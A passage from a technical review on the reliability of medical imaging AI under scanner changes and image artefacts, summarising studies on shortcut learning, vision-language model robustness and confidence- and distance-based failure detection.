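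The stricter test also exposed a software error that had created an artificial shortcut. The program that cut the liver out of each scan had returned an empty region in 115 examinations. On two scanners, 74 of the 93 affected patients had cirrhosis, but none of the 22 on the third did. A forest trained on the first two scanners could therefore learn that an empty region meant cirrhosis. Its AUROC for cirrhosis on the third scanner was 0.171, far worse than guessing. In the mixed test it was 0.726, so the error was not apparent there. After the researchers fixed the error, the AUROC was 0.519 on the third scanner and 0.568 in the mixed test.

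Adjusting the forest's measurements to reduce differences between scanners did not remove the traces of the scanner. After ComBat, a common statistical adjustment, a classifier could still identify the scanner with an AUROC of 0.999. None of the adjustments made the forest clearly better than the neural network.

Adding 40 labelled examinations from the new scanner helped more. It raised the forest's AUROC for at least moderate scarring on the Philips scanner from 0.566 to 0.773. The AUROC for cirrhosis rose from 0.576 to 0.693 on the larger group of Siemens images and from 0.533 to 0.595 on the smaller one.

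The decision threshold did not transfer well either. On the larger Siemens group, the neural network ranked patients better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.678 for cirrhosis. But with the usual threshold of 0.5, its accuracy was only 39%, the same as labelling every patient free of cirrhosis. A threshold chosen using labels from that group raised accuracy to 74%, compared with 61% for labelling every patient cirrhotic.

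Pritha and colleagues caution that they used one of the three scanners as a check while developing their methods. They also had no images from an independent group of patients.

### One CT scan, two reconstructions

A computer can reconstruct the same raw CT measurements with two different kernels, giving two images of the same patient at the same moment. Soliman (2026), in *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI*, used such pairs to test a program that finds and measures lung nodules (small spots that can be early cancers). Differences in patients, disease rates or labels therefore can't explain any change in the program's output, though the results cover only CT and a single program.

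Switching from a soft to a sharp kernel changed the measured diameter of 155 nodules by an average of 0.27 mm, which moved 8 of them (5.2%) across a size limit that guidelines use to decide on follow-up. In a larger set of 367 nodules, 12% of those between 6 and 10 mm crossed a limit, but none above 10 mm did. The program's confidence that it had found a nodule did not change significantly.

Simulated noise, added to imitate a lower radiation dose, had the opposite effect. The program became less confident about nodules, especially those under 6 mm, but its measurements stayed about the same. It rarely missed a nodule completely. A hospital that checked only whether the program still found nodules would therefore overlook the errors caused by the kernel.

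The file's metadata may not reveal such a change. Scans of a test object carried the same kernel label even though the scanner had reconstructed them by different methods. Software that measured the scans' noise and sharpness could tell these methods apart with an AUROC of 0.995. Soliman also found that simulation can overestimate an effect. A simulated kernel change altered diameters by about 1 mm, almost four times as much as the real change did.

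### Studies that found little effect

*TriALS* (Elbatel, Ghonim and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which programs outlined liver tumours and other lesions on CT scans from Egypt and China. Pixel size, slice thickness and other settings differed significantly between most pairs of centres. On scans with contrast dye, the best program had Dice scores (which measure overlap from 0 to 1) of 0.721 and 0.791 at the two centres that had supplied training images. It scored 0.750 at a third hospital that had supplied none.

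The differences between centres were not statistically significant, but Elbatel and colleagues call the result inconclusive, and the study could easily have missed a real effect. The test sets contained only 17, 28 and 25 patients, and the comparison used average scores from six or seven teams instead of scores for individual patients. The third hospital also had similar scanners and patients to the Chinese training centre.

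The gaps were wider on scans without dye, where the best scores were 0.471 in Egypt, 0.586 at the first Chinese centre and 0.651 at the unseen hospital. Most of the training images came from Egypt, so unfamiliarity cannot explain why scores were lowest there. Lesions in the Egyptian scans were much smaller than those at the first Chinese centre, though the scans were also noisier.

Two studies of prostate MRI also point to small effects. *A comprehensive framework for multi-class prostate cancer classification using biparametric MRI* reports that a program outlined the prostate almost equally well on scanners with stronger and weaker magnets, with Dice scores of 0.935 and 0.928. *Application of a validated prostate MRI deep learning system* describes a program trained on 806 examinations from one manufacturer's scanners. Adding 204 examinations from a second institution did not improve the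 program, and the size of the training set mattered more than the variety of scanners. Outlining a whole organ is easier than finding a small tumour in it, and scanners from one manufacturer have much in common, so neither result contradicts the larger drops in performance reported elsewhere.

### Separating the scanner from the patients

A change in disease rate can make a model look better or worse even if its ability to recognise the disease stays the same. When Zech and colleagues set the NIH model to detect about 95% of pneumonias, only 1.5% of the X-rays it flagged at the NIH were positive. At Mount Sinai the figure was 40%, although the model's AUROC was lower there. Almost all of the increase came from Mount Sinai's higher rate of pneumonia. AUROC within one hospital does not depend on the disease rate itself, so it is better for comparing hospitals. Combining data from several hospitals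 can make AUROC misleading, as it did with the 0.931 for the NIH and Mount Sinai.

Labelling differences need a separate check. The Mount Sinai labels counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the other hospitals used. Some of the model's apparent errors elsewhere may therefore have come from different definitions of a positive X-ray. Researchers can test this by labelling images from both hospitals by the same rule and repeating the test. DeGrave and colleagues did something similar by counting Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Performance still dropped, so the original difference in labels was not the main cause.

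Patients can also differ in age, how ill they are and what other conditions they have. Researchers can compare patients who are similar in these respects, but only if the hospitals recorded this information. A better method is to scan the same people on several machines, which keeps the patients and their diseases constant. This is expensive, and with X-rays or CT it exposes people to extra radiation, so such data come mostly from MRI.

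A network's features may reveal the scanner without affecting its predictions, as with the fetal ultrasound model described earlier. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) studied this in photoacoustic imaging, a newer technique that combines laser light with ultrasound. They used images of 295 people, about half with narrowed leg arteries, from two machines of the same model. After they corrected each machine's known faults, a network could still tell the machines apart perfectly.

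Bender and colleagues then trained networks to detect the disease. The networks performed about equally well on both machines when the disease was equally common among people scanned on each, but when it was more common on one machine, they overestimated it there and underestimated it on the other. The bias was visible even at a correlation of 0.25 between machine and disease, which means disease rates of 62.5% and 37.5% if each machine scans the same number of people and half of all those scanned are ill. Part of the difference between the machines may come from their being different versions of the same scanner model, but the study shows that hospitals cannot assume that two machines with the same name produce interchangeable images.

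This experiment tested a shortcut, because both machines supplied training images. For unseen scanners, too, how easily a scanner can be identified is a poor guide to how much it harms predictions. Pritha and colleagues compared 13 sets of image features and found no significant relation between how clearly the features identified the scanner and how well a model performed on a new one. Avci, Borges and colleagues (2026), in *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability*, processed brain MRI scans of the same people from several sites to make the scans look more alike. A classifier's accuracy at identifying the site fell from 79% to 42%, but the average error of a model that estimated age from the scans barely changed, going from 8.80 to 8.89 years.

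## Are larger and newer models more reliable?

Newer models usually diagnose ordinary medical images more accurately than older ones, but there is little evidence that artefacts affect them less. Five of six chest X-ray models pretrained on images and reports still detected pneumothorax better in patients with a drain. In a benchmark of 40 models that answer questions about images, the commercial models lost about as much accuracy on degraded images as the weaker ones. No published study appears to have measured how ink, rulers or implanted devices affect the general-purpose models current in late 2026.

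### What more training data can change

Many newer systems are foundation models, which developers pretrain on large, broad collections and then adapt to many tasks. One of them, the skin model PanDerm, was trained on over two million images, according to *Revolutionizing dermatopathology using AI in skin diagnostics*. That is about 200 times as many as HAM10000 contains. A collection that large probably includes many kinds of ink, ruler and camera, so fewer artefacts will be completely new to the model. The pacemaker experiment in *RadEdit* gives this some support, since the model trained on more varied images was less affected.

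More varied training can also improve accuracy in general. Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model whose training now includes whole CT and MRI scans. The model classified conditions more accurately than its predecessor, by 11 percentage points on MRI and 3 on CT.

Higher accuracy can make a shortcut less harmful even if the model still uses it. In the earlier example, the ruler doubled the probability of melanoma from 10% to 20%. If a better model found more evidence against melanoma in the same lesion and put the probability at 0.1%, the same ruler would raise it to only 0.2%, which would not change any decision.

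Larger and newer models may not be more reliable, because pretraining does not change the labelled images used to adapt them. If chest drains accompany pneumothorax in those images, the final classifier will still learn to treat drains as a sign of pneumothorax, and a larger model may detect them better.

Extra training data can even turn a previously unseen artefact into a shortcut. In Boland and colleagues' chest X-ray experiments, the squares had little effect until they were correlated with the diagnosis in the training images. More data therefore helps most when the artefact appears about equally often in images with and without the disease.

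### Chest drains and models trained on reports

CLIP (contrastive language–image pretraining) trains an image network and a text network together, so that a picture and its description produce similar lists of numbers. Medical versions can learn from X-rays and radiologists' reports on them, which saves developers from labelling each image. But a report may mention both a pneumothorax and the drain used to treat it, so the model can learn to associate the two, as older classifiers did.

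Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six such models without any further training, which researchers call zero-shot classification. For each X-ray, they measured how similar the image was to the phrase "Chest Pneumothorax" and to "Chest No Findings". If these similarities are *s*₁ and *s*₂, the probability of pneumothorax is

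$$p = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}}$$

They used images from ChestX-ray14 to compare a group in which every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain with a group in which none did. Their main measure was based on the precision–recall curve, which shows how the share of flagged images that are truly positive changes as the model finds more of the cases. They adjusted the measure for how common the disease was in each group, so that 0 means guessing and 1 means a perfect score.

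Five models scored between 0.09 and 0.30 higher in the group with drains. The exception was CXR-CLIP, which had an AUROC of only 0.45 for pneumothorax on another dataset and so could hardly detect the disease. Because nobody had trained a final classifier on ChestX-ray14 for this test, the models must have learned to use drains during pretraining, unless the untreated pneumothoraces were harder to see.

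All six models were also poorly calibrated. Three of them gave nearly every image a probability close to 0.5, although two of the three ranked patients fairly well. The formula may produce these probabilities whether or not a drain is present, because it gives 0.525 when the two similarities differ by only 0.1.

Pedersen and colleagues tested MedCLIP, one of these six models, after training 17 linear probes on labelled images. The last probe, which gave the final prediction, had an AUROC for pneumothorax on ChestX-ray14 of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

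This gap of 0.03 looks like a large improvement on the 0.17 found in the CheXNet copy, but the two tests differ. Pedersen and colleagues also divided the negative images by drain, so each of their figures appears to compare patients with the same drain status. If a drain raised every score by the same amount, neither figure would change. The overall AUROC, 0.839, combines four comparisons:

| Images with pneumothorax | Images without pneumothorax | Share of all pairs | AUROC |
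|---|---|---|---|
| Drain | Drain | 29% | 0.840 |
| No drain | No drain | 20% | 0.812 |
| Drain | No drain | 34% | Not reported |
| No drain | Drain | 17% | Not reported |

The two missing values, weighted by their shares, must average about 0.85 to give the total of 0.839. Both could be 0.85, which would suggest little reliance on drains. But if the third value were 0.95, the fourth would be 0.64, and the model would often rank a patient with an untreated pneumothorax below a treated patient whose lung had recovered. The published figures are consistent with both cases, and the software labels for drains in negative images were unreliable anyway.

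The final probe was poorly calibrated and overconfident, slightly less so for patients with drains. This is weak evidence of a shortcut, because pneumothorax was more than three times as common in the test images as in the training images (10.4% against 3.1%), and a change in disease rate alone can make calibration worse.

Pedersen and colleagues also trained probes to detect an enlarged heart in images from two manufacturers' machines. The prevalence was roughly 9% on both, so the type of machine gave almost no clue to the diagnosis. The probes had similar calibration on both machines, with an AUROC of 0.917 on one and 0.893 on the other. This fits the view that a model's reliance on an artefact depends on the artefact's link to the diagnosis, but it is only one example.

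MedCLIP is newer than CheXNet but differs from it mainly in how it was trained. Its image network is still a CNN, and Pedersen and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment on transformers, the design behind most recent large models.

### Noise, motion and other image faults

Vision-language models accept an image and a written question, and most reply in words. In *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.2, MedGemma and BiomedCLIP, which gives only probabilities. They used 200 images each from brain MRI, chest X-rays and optical coherence tomography (OCT), which shows the layers of the retina. Half of the images in each set showed disease.

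The researchers altered the images in five ways: noise, motion, uneven brightness, cropping and rotation. Weak alterations left the images readable, while strong ones made a diagnosis impossible. The table shows average results. The changes are relative, so a fall from 0.70 to 0.63 would count as 10%.

| Image type | Accuracy on original images | Relative change with weak artefacts | Share of strong artefacts flagged |
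|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.645 | −3.3% | 19.4% |
| Retinal OCT | 0.602 | −9.1% | 12.8% |
| Chest X-ray | 0.604 | −10.5% | 11.5% |

Some individual results differ greatly from the averages. Weak noise lowered BiomedCLIP's accuracy on chest X-rays from 0.760 to 0.466, which is worse than guessing. Cropping raised the accuracy of one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on MRI by 13%, perhaps because it removed empty background. An accuracy of 0.65 measured on 200 images has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the smaller changes may be due to chance.

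Cheng and colleagues counted a refusal to answer as an error. This particularly affected GPT-4o, which refused more often when asked to reason step by step. Its sensitivity on chest X-rays with motion artefacts was 0.809 when it had to give a one-word answer and 0.331 when it had to explain its reasoning. Some of the measured changes therefore reflect how often the model refused to answer rather than how well it interpreted the image.

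A newer version of a model can be worse at noticing that an image is badly degraded. With an ordinary prompt, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 82.5% of MRI scans with strong motion artefacts, while the October version flagged 62.9%. GPT-4o flagged 23.0%.

Liu, Ning and colleagues (*MedQ-Deg*, 2026) ran a much larger test, with 40 models and 24,894 multiple-choice questions. They applied 18 kinds of degradation, each at two levels of severity that radiologists helped to set. The next table gives some of the models' average accuracy across six types of question. The number in MedGemma's name is its size in billions of weights.

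| Model | Accuracy on degraded images | Drop from original images (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64.5% | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 49.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 47.5% | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.1% | 3.1 |
| MedGemma 4B | 35.0% | 1.9 |
| MedGemma 27B | 31.4% | 2.4 |
| Average of all 40 | 36.6% | 3.0 |

GPT-5 was much more accurate than GPT-4o, but its accuracy fell by about the same amount on images with unfamiliar artefacts. Weak models have fewer correct answers to lose, so the share of correct answers lost is a fairer comparison. GPT-5 lost about 5%, compared with 8% for the average model. The newer GPT-5.1 lost 11% and did worse than GPT-5 on both measures. The larger MedGemma was also less accurate than the smaller one.

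Of the five categories of degradation, the one that Liu and colleagues call "artifacts" lowered average accuracy the most, by 5.4 points in commercial models, 5.3 in open general-purpose models and 5.5 in medical ones. This category covers imaging faults, such as the streaks in a CT image reconstructed from too few measurements, but not ink or pacemakers. The similar drops therefore show only that neither commercial development nor medical training protected the models from imaging faults.

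### Clues in medical benchmarks

A model that can answer from the wording of a question will do almost as well when the image is degraded, so a small drop in performance does not prove that it reads degraded images well. Liu and colleagues asked radiologists to remove questions that a model could easily answer from the text, but clues in the wording can be hard to spot.

In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models could answer 7,706 questions from six medical image benchmarks with and without the image. Across 13 setups of openly available models, average accuracy was 62.6% with the image, question and answer options, 54.0% without the image, and 29.7% with only the answer options. Much of a high score on these benchmarks could therefore come from medical knowledge and test-taking clues instead of the image.

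Some clues were marks added to the images, such as arrows and circles. The researchers used software to erase these marks from the images for 200 questions and compared the models' answers before and after. Accuracy fell by 3.2 percentage points for the smallest Qwen3.5 model, which has 0.8 billion weights, and by 3.75 points for one with 35 billion. GPT-5.4-mini lost 3.55 points, or about seven questions. Some other models often mentioned the marks but lost little accuracy without them.

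An arrow can be a legitimate clue, because a doctor would also look where it points, and in some questions it shows which structure to identify. The arrow becomes a problem when people take the score as evidence that the model can find the disease unaided.

Medical devices in the images rarely revealed the answer. Of 1,347 suspected cases, Wang and colleagues confirmed only 9 and judged another 48 borderline. They did not try to erase the devices, because that could have changed the medical content of the images.

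They also assembled 1,000 questions with fewer of these clues. On this set, the models' accuracy was 5.2% without the image and 26.6% with all inputs. The first figure is well below chance, so the selection must have favoured questions that models tend to get wrong. The low scores therefore come partly from this selection and do not measure how much the models had relied on clues before.

### Realistic skin images

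The best recent evidence of progress in dermatology is a study by Anriot and colleagues, published in *JAMA Dermatology* in June 2026. It used 1,117 cases that included rare and difficult lesions and kept the uneven image quality of ordinary practice, according to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*. The researchers compared 652 physicians with an older CNN and two versions of PanDerm. Each physician assessed 100 randomly selected cases, according to EMJ's *Skin Cancer Diagnosis AI Falls Short of Experts*. The task was to choose among nine diagnostic categories.

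| Reader or model | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Older CNN | 56.7% |
| Physicians with less than 1 year of experience | 59.1% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| PanDerm with dermoscopic images, clinical photographs and patient data | 66.3% |
| PanDerm with dermoscopic images only | 72.2% |
| Physicians with more than 10 years of experience | 74.2% |

PanDerm was 15.5 percentage points more accurate than the CNN on images of uneven quality. But the study did not isolate the effect of artefacts, because it did not compare images of the same lesion with and without ink or a ruler. PanDerm may have been better at recognising lesions but just as sensitive to marks. The version that also received photographs and patient data did worse.

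When the task was only to separate benign from malignant lesions, the image-only version had a specificity of 94%, compared with 65% for the physicians. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.82. This implies a sensitivity of about 70%, so it missed roughly three in ten malignant lesions, more than the most experienced dermatologists did.

PanDerm's advantage also depends on how developers use it. *A Hierarchical Benchmark of Foundation Models for Dermatology* (Yuceyalcin, Yilmaz and Temelkuran, 2026) compared a range of models by freezing them and training small classifiers on their features to distinguish 40 types of skin lesion. Most of the newer models beat ResNet-50, which scored 58.8% on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. The base version of PanDerm scored 64.1%, but the larger version came last with 36.7%. Training the whole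 network further might have changed that order. This benchmark did not test artefacts either.

### General-purpose models in late 2026

*Trick-or-Treat* (Banerjee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of the latest general-purpose models, and examined GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1. It paired each of 40 real chest X-rays with a synthetic photograph of a harmless feature that could be mistaken for a sign of disease, such as acne for chickenpox or nail polish for discoloured nails. The models had to describe the photograph, first on its own and then alongside the X-ray.

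| Model | False signs of disease, photograph alone | False signs of disease, with X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 35.0% | 45.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25.0% | 45.0% |

In one case, GPT-6 Astra correctly identified the artefact in the photograph as pale-yellow nail polish. When the researchers added an X-ray showing fluid around both lungs, the model instead described the nails as thick and discoloured. Together, such nails and the fluid would suggest a rare disease called yellow nail syndrome.

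The increase is unlikely to be due to chance for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, but it could be for Gemini 4 Argon. Banerjee and colleagues chose features that were easy to mistake for disease, so these error rates would not apply to ordinary photographs. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, judged the answers, which may have introduced some errors. The experiment changed the context around an artefact and did not compare the same photograph with and without one.

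An earlier generation of models was also sensitive to the order of scan slices, which should not affect the diagnosis. Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, gave models brain MRI scans from 90 patients and asked which of two kinds of tumour each patient had. Reversing the slice order changed GPT-5.4's answer for 5.6% of patients on one type of scan and 14.4% on another. Despite its medical training, MedGemma 27B changed its answer more often, for 23.9% and 48.9% of patients respectively.

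The newest general-purpose models in each of these experiments were as follows:

| Study | Newest general-purpose models | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Noise, motion, brightness, cropping, rotation |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18 kinds of image degradation |
| Khoramfar and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Order of slices and answer labels |
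| Wang and colleagues (*MedQA-MM*) | GPT-5.4 family | Arrows and other added marks |
| Banerjee and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Fable 5.1 | A chest X-ray added to a misleading photograph |

Researchers could use the paired Heidelberg images to test how ink affects current models. But those images are public, so current models may have been trained on them. New pairs of photographs would give a more reliable result.

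## Does the model lose confidence when it meets an unfamiliar artefact?

An unfamiliar artefact can lower a model's confidence, leave it unchanged or raise it. In one direct test, skin classifiers trained on images without rulers were about as confident on images with a ruler as on images without one. Scores that compare the model's internal features for an image with those for the training images are usually better than confidence at detecting the artefact, but they tend to be worse at identifying wrong diagnoses.

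### The assumption behind referral

Many safety designs depend on a warning from the model itself. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, describe the plan: software detects predictions that are likely to be wrong and refers those cases to a person. The usual warning signal is low softmax confidence. This is the probability that the classifier assigns to its preferred class:

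$$S_{\text{softmax}}(x) = \max_y p(y|x)$$

With two classes, the model's confidence is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, where *p* is the predicted probability of one class, so it never falls below 0.5. A clinic might accept predictions with a confidence above 0.9 and send the rest to a dermatologist.

This protects patients from an unfamiliar artefact only if the artefact pushes the probability towards 0.5. The network's arithmetic does not ensure that, for the reasons given earlier about extrapolation. In the earlier example, a pen line raised a melanoma probability from 0.30 to 0.59, so confidence fell from 0.70 to 0.59. If the probability had started at 0.60, the same line would have raised both the probability and the confidence to 0.84.

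A model's confidence is an imperfect guide to whether it is right, even on familiar images. Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets, with no change of hospital or equipment between training and testing, and concluded that detecting errors was far from solved.

### Rulers and ultrasound annotations

Anthony and Kamnitsas tested whether models lose confidence when they meet an unfamiliar artefact, using two public collections that they sorted by hand into images with and without an artefact. The skin collection had 1,403 images without a ruler and 250 with one, and the task was to separate moles from other lesions. The breast ultrasound collection had 552 images without annotations and 228 with them, to be classified as normal, benign or malignant. They trained two CNN designs, ResNet18 and VGG16, on 90% of the artefact-free images, kept the other 10%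 for testing, and repeated the training with five random seeds.

They also made a counterfactual copy of each of the 478 images with artefacts. They outlined each ruler or annotation, covered it with pixels from elsewhere in the same picture and smoothed the edges. They chose this over an image generator because it might add a new artefact or alter the signs of disease.

Comparing the original images with their copies showed that an artefact could raise a model's confidence in its answer. Without the artefact, some wrong predictions became right and some right ones became wrong.

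An artefact with no diagnostic meaning can correct a diagnosis by chance. For example, if a ruler lowers the model's score for "mole" in every image, some lesions that the model would have mistaken for moles will get the right label, and its accuracy on images with rulers will look better than it should. At another clinic that uses rulers mainly beside moles, the same effect will cause the model to mislabel some of those moles.

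### Measuring distance instead of confidence

The Mahalanobis score ignores the model's answer and measures how unusual an image's features are. Anthony and Kamnitsas averaged each feature map in a chosen layer, which gives a list of numbers *z* for every image. For each class *y* in the training data, they calculated the mean *μ* of these lists and the covariance matrix *Σ*, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The squared distance from a new image to the class, and the score, are then

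$$d_y(x) = (z-\mu_y)^{\top}\,\Sigma_y^{-1}\,(z-\mu_y), \qquad S_{\text{Mahal}}(x) = -\min_y d_y(x)$$

Because of the minus sign, a higher score indicates a more familiar image, just as higher confidence does. An image counts as familiar if it lies close to any one of the classes.

Dividing by the variance makes a shift add more to the distance when the feature normally varies little. For example, two unrelated features might have variances of 4 and 0.25. If an image starts at the class mean, an artefact that shifts the first feature by 2 adds 2²/4 = 1 to the squared distance. The same shift in the second feature adds 2²/0.25 = 16.

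The diagnosis may depend on these features quite differently. Suppose both are in the last layer, and the melanoma logit has a weight of 1 on the first feature and 0 on the second. A shift of 2 in the first feature can raise the melanoma probability from 0.30 to 0.76. The diagnosis then changes to melanoma and confidence rises from 0.70 to 0.76, but the squared distance grows by only 1. A shift of 2 in the second feature adds 16 to the squared distance but leaves the diagnosis unchanged. A distance score would therefore flag the harmless change and could miss the harmful one, while a confidence score would flag neither.

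### Noticing the artefact and noticing the error

Anthony and Kamnitsas measured how well each score separated familiar images from those with the artefact, and how well it separated right predictions from wrong ones. The table gives the AUROCs for ResNet18.

| Artefact and score | Familiar or unfamiliar image | Right or wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers, softmax confidence | 0.493 | 0.640 |
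| Rulers, Mahalanobis score | 0.769 | 0.621 |
| Ultrasound annotations, softmax confidence | 0.558 | 0.663 |
| Ultrasound annotations, Mahalanobis score | 0.771 | 0.527 |

For rulers, softmax confidence was no better than chance at detecting unfamiliar images. The Mahalanobis score did much better, but the two measures were almost equal at detecting errors. The difference between the two tasks was greater for ultrasound, where the Mahalanobis score detected annotations about as well as it had detected rulers but was close to chance at detecting errors. VGG16 showed the same pattern on both collections.

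Neither score would make a good safety check by itself. Even with the best result for finding errors, 0.663, a wrong prediction would have higher confidence than a right one about a third of the time.

One variant, DICE, did fairly well at both tasks. It recalculates the output using only some of the network's weights, and it reached 0.685 and 0.678 on rulers with ResNet18. But Anthony and Kamnitsas tuned it on images with the artefact, which a hospital could not do for an artefact it had never encountered, and they present its results as an upper bound.

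Detecting unfamiliar images is a different task from detecting likely misdiagnoses, because an unfamiliar image isn't necessarily hard to diagnose. A plainly benign mole beside a ruler should trigger an alarm for unfamiliarity but not for error. An early melanoma that looks like a benign mole is hard to diagnose even when photographed in the usual way, so it should trigger only the error alarm.

Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, found a similar split in fetal ultrasound. They calculated the same eight measures of uncertainty from a model that identifies which part of the fetus an image shows and from models trained on other tasks, such as recognising the scanner. The scanner models were best at detecting images from another hospital or from simpler machines, but the body-part model's own uncertainty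 was generally the better guide to which of its predictions to withhold. Wong and colleagues recommend choosing a method by how well it detects unfamiliar images if the aim is to monitor whether a hospital's images have changed, and by how well it identifies predictions to withhold if the aim is to refer individual patients.

Researchers disagree about which of the two tasks should be used to evaluate these scores. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that the scores all serve one goal, catching a classifier's errors, and should be compared on how well they do that. In their large comparison, plain softmax confidence performed best overall.

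Anthony and Kamnitsas object that this standard gives a score credit for keeping an answer that was right only because of an artefact. In later work, Anthony and colleagues add that an artefact can hide the evidence a diagnosis needs, so a person should check the image even if the model is right. But rulers appear in 14% of the ISIC 2019 images, so under this policy a perfect ruler detector would send all of those to a doctor, including many that the model would have diagnosed correctly. The policy makes most sense when nobody has yet tested how the artefact affects the model.

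### Using both scores

Anthony and Kamnitsas then used the scores to filter VGG16's predictions, with thresholds based on familiar test images. Filtering by softmax confidence made the remaining predictions more accurate, but it hardly reduced the proportion of images with artefacts. Among the artefact images that passed, the share classified correctly only because of the artefact went up, so part of the apparent improvement was luck that might not last. Filtering by Mahalanobis score removed more of the artefact images, but the remaining predictions could be less accurate than with no filter.

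The researchers therefore applied the Mahalanobis filter first and the softmax filter to whatever passed it. The remaining predictions were more accurate and fewer of them depended on an artefact, but the two filters together rejected more images. If each filter alone kept 80% of ordinary images, and the filters were independent, together they would keep 64%. A clinic would then have to review 36 of every 100 ordinary images instead of 20, in addition to the unusual ones.

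Some of the gain may come from rejecting more images. A stricter softmax threshold would also have raised accuracy, though it would probably not have removed the images with rulers, because the model's confidence was unrelated to whether a ruler was present. A fairer comparison would set the filters to reject the same number of images.

Recent work on everyday photographs suggests that measuring feature distance helps most when the images have changed. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, point out that a small change in an image's features can leave the output probabilities, and therefore the model's confidence, the same. They added a measure of how typical the features are of the predicted class. The combined score matched or beat softmax confidence at detecting errors in 382 of 385 tests on shifted images, with larger gains where softmax had done worse.

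*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) found the opposite on familiar photographs. Softmax confidence detected errors with an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.881 for a score that merged confidence and a related measure with distance. With a guaranteed error rate of at most 5%, the merged score accepted 81% of images, while the best confidence-based rule accepted 85%. The study trained only one network and used a simpler distance than Mahalanobis, so the result may not generalise. Still, it suggests keeping the two filters separate, since merging them can weaken a good error signal.

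Another option is to alter the image slightly, for example by rotating or blurring it, and check whether the answer changes. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested this on everyday and medical images. On unaltered test images, the method was worse than softmax confidence at finding errors, and it needed 8 to 15 times as much computing with one group of CNNs. It helped on noisy everyday photographs, but not with other kinds of change. They proved that an alteration can change the answer only if it moves the logits far enough to close the gap between the top two classes. If an artefact makes the logit for a wrong diagnosis much higher than the others, slight alterations will tend not to change the answer.

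### How far the ruler result goes

Anthony and Kamnitsas held back only 10% of the artefact-free images for testing, about 140 skin images and 55 ultrasound images. The 0.02 gap between the two scores for finding errors on images with rulers could therefore easily be due to chance.

The ruler comparison is still reasonably fair, because 59% of the lesions were moles both with and without a ruler. The ultrasound comparison is not, because only 7 of the 228 annotated images (3%) were normal, compared with 23% of the images without annotations. Staff presumably annotate images when there is something to measure. A score could therefore separate the two groups partly because more of the annotated images show a lump.

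The hand-edited copies may also contain traces of the editing. These traces could affect the findings about which predictions depended on the artefact, but not the AUROCs in the table, which come from the original images.

ResNet18 and VGG16 are old designs, but the follow-up by Anthony and colleagues also tested a transformer, ViT-B/32. They trained it on skin images without artefacts and measured how well several scores detected ink and small colour charts. The ranges in the table cover different artefact colours, and the next section discusses the effect of colour.

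| Score | Ink | Colour charts |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Dropout | 0.72 | 0.59–0.60 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.73–0.75 | 0.71–0.72 |
| Mahalanobis score | 0.69–0.79 | 0.91 |

Softmax confidence fell somewhat on images with ink, though the inked lesions may have been harder to diagnose. On VGG16, softmax confidence scored 0.45 for colour charts, so the model tended to be slightly more confident on images with a chart than on images without one.

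The Mahalanobis figures are optimistic because Anthony and colleagues tried the score on every layer and reported the best layer for each type of artefact. Softmax confidence involves no such choice.

### Ensembles and dropout

A deep ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks, each trained from different random starting weights. If an unfamiliar artefact pushes their predictions in different directions, the average should become less certain. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times, switching off a random selection of its units each time, and combines the answers. This approximates a Bayesian neural network, in which the weights are uncertain instead of fixed.

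Averaging the predictions of an ensemble's members can hide their disagreement. In the earlier example of two classifiers that differed only by chance, ink changed a probability of 0.30 to 0.59 in one and 0.11 in the other. Their average is 0.35, so the ensemble's confidence is 0.65, close to the 0.70 it had without ink. Averaging has largely cancelled the error, but the small drop in confidence gives little warning of the ink. If all the members respond to the mark in the same way, averaging neither cancels the error nor provides a warning.

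For rulers, an ensemble of ResNet18 networks separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 0.499, compared with 0.493 for a single network, and both are close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Dropout made no difference. Ensembles looked more promising with transformers, especially on colour charts, but the Mahalanobis score was still far better there.

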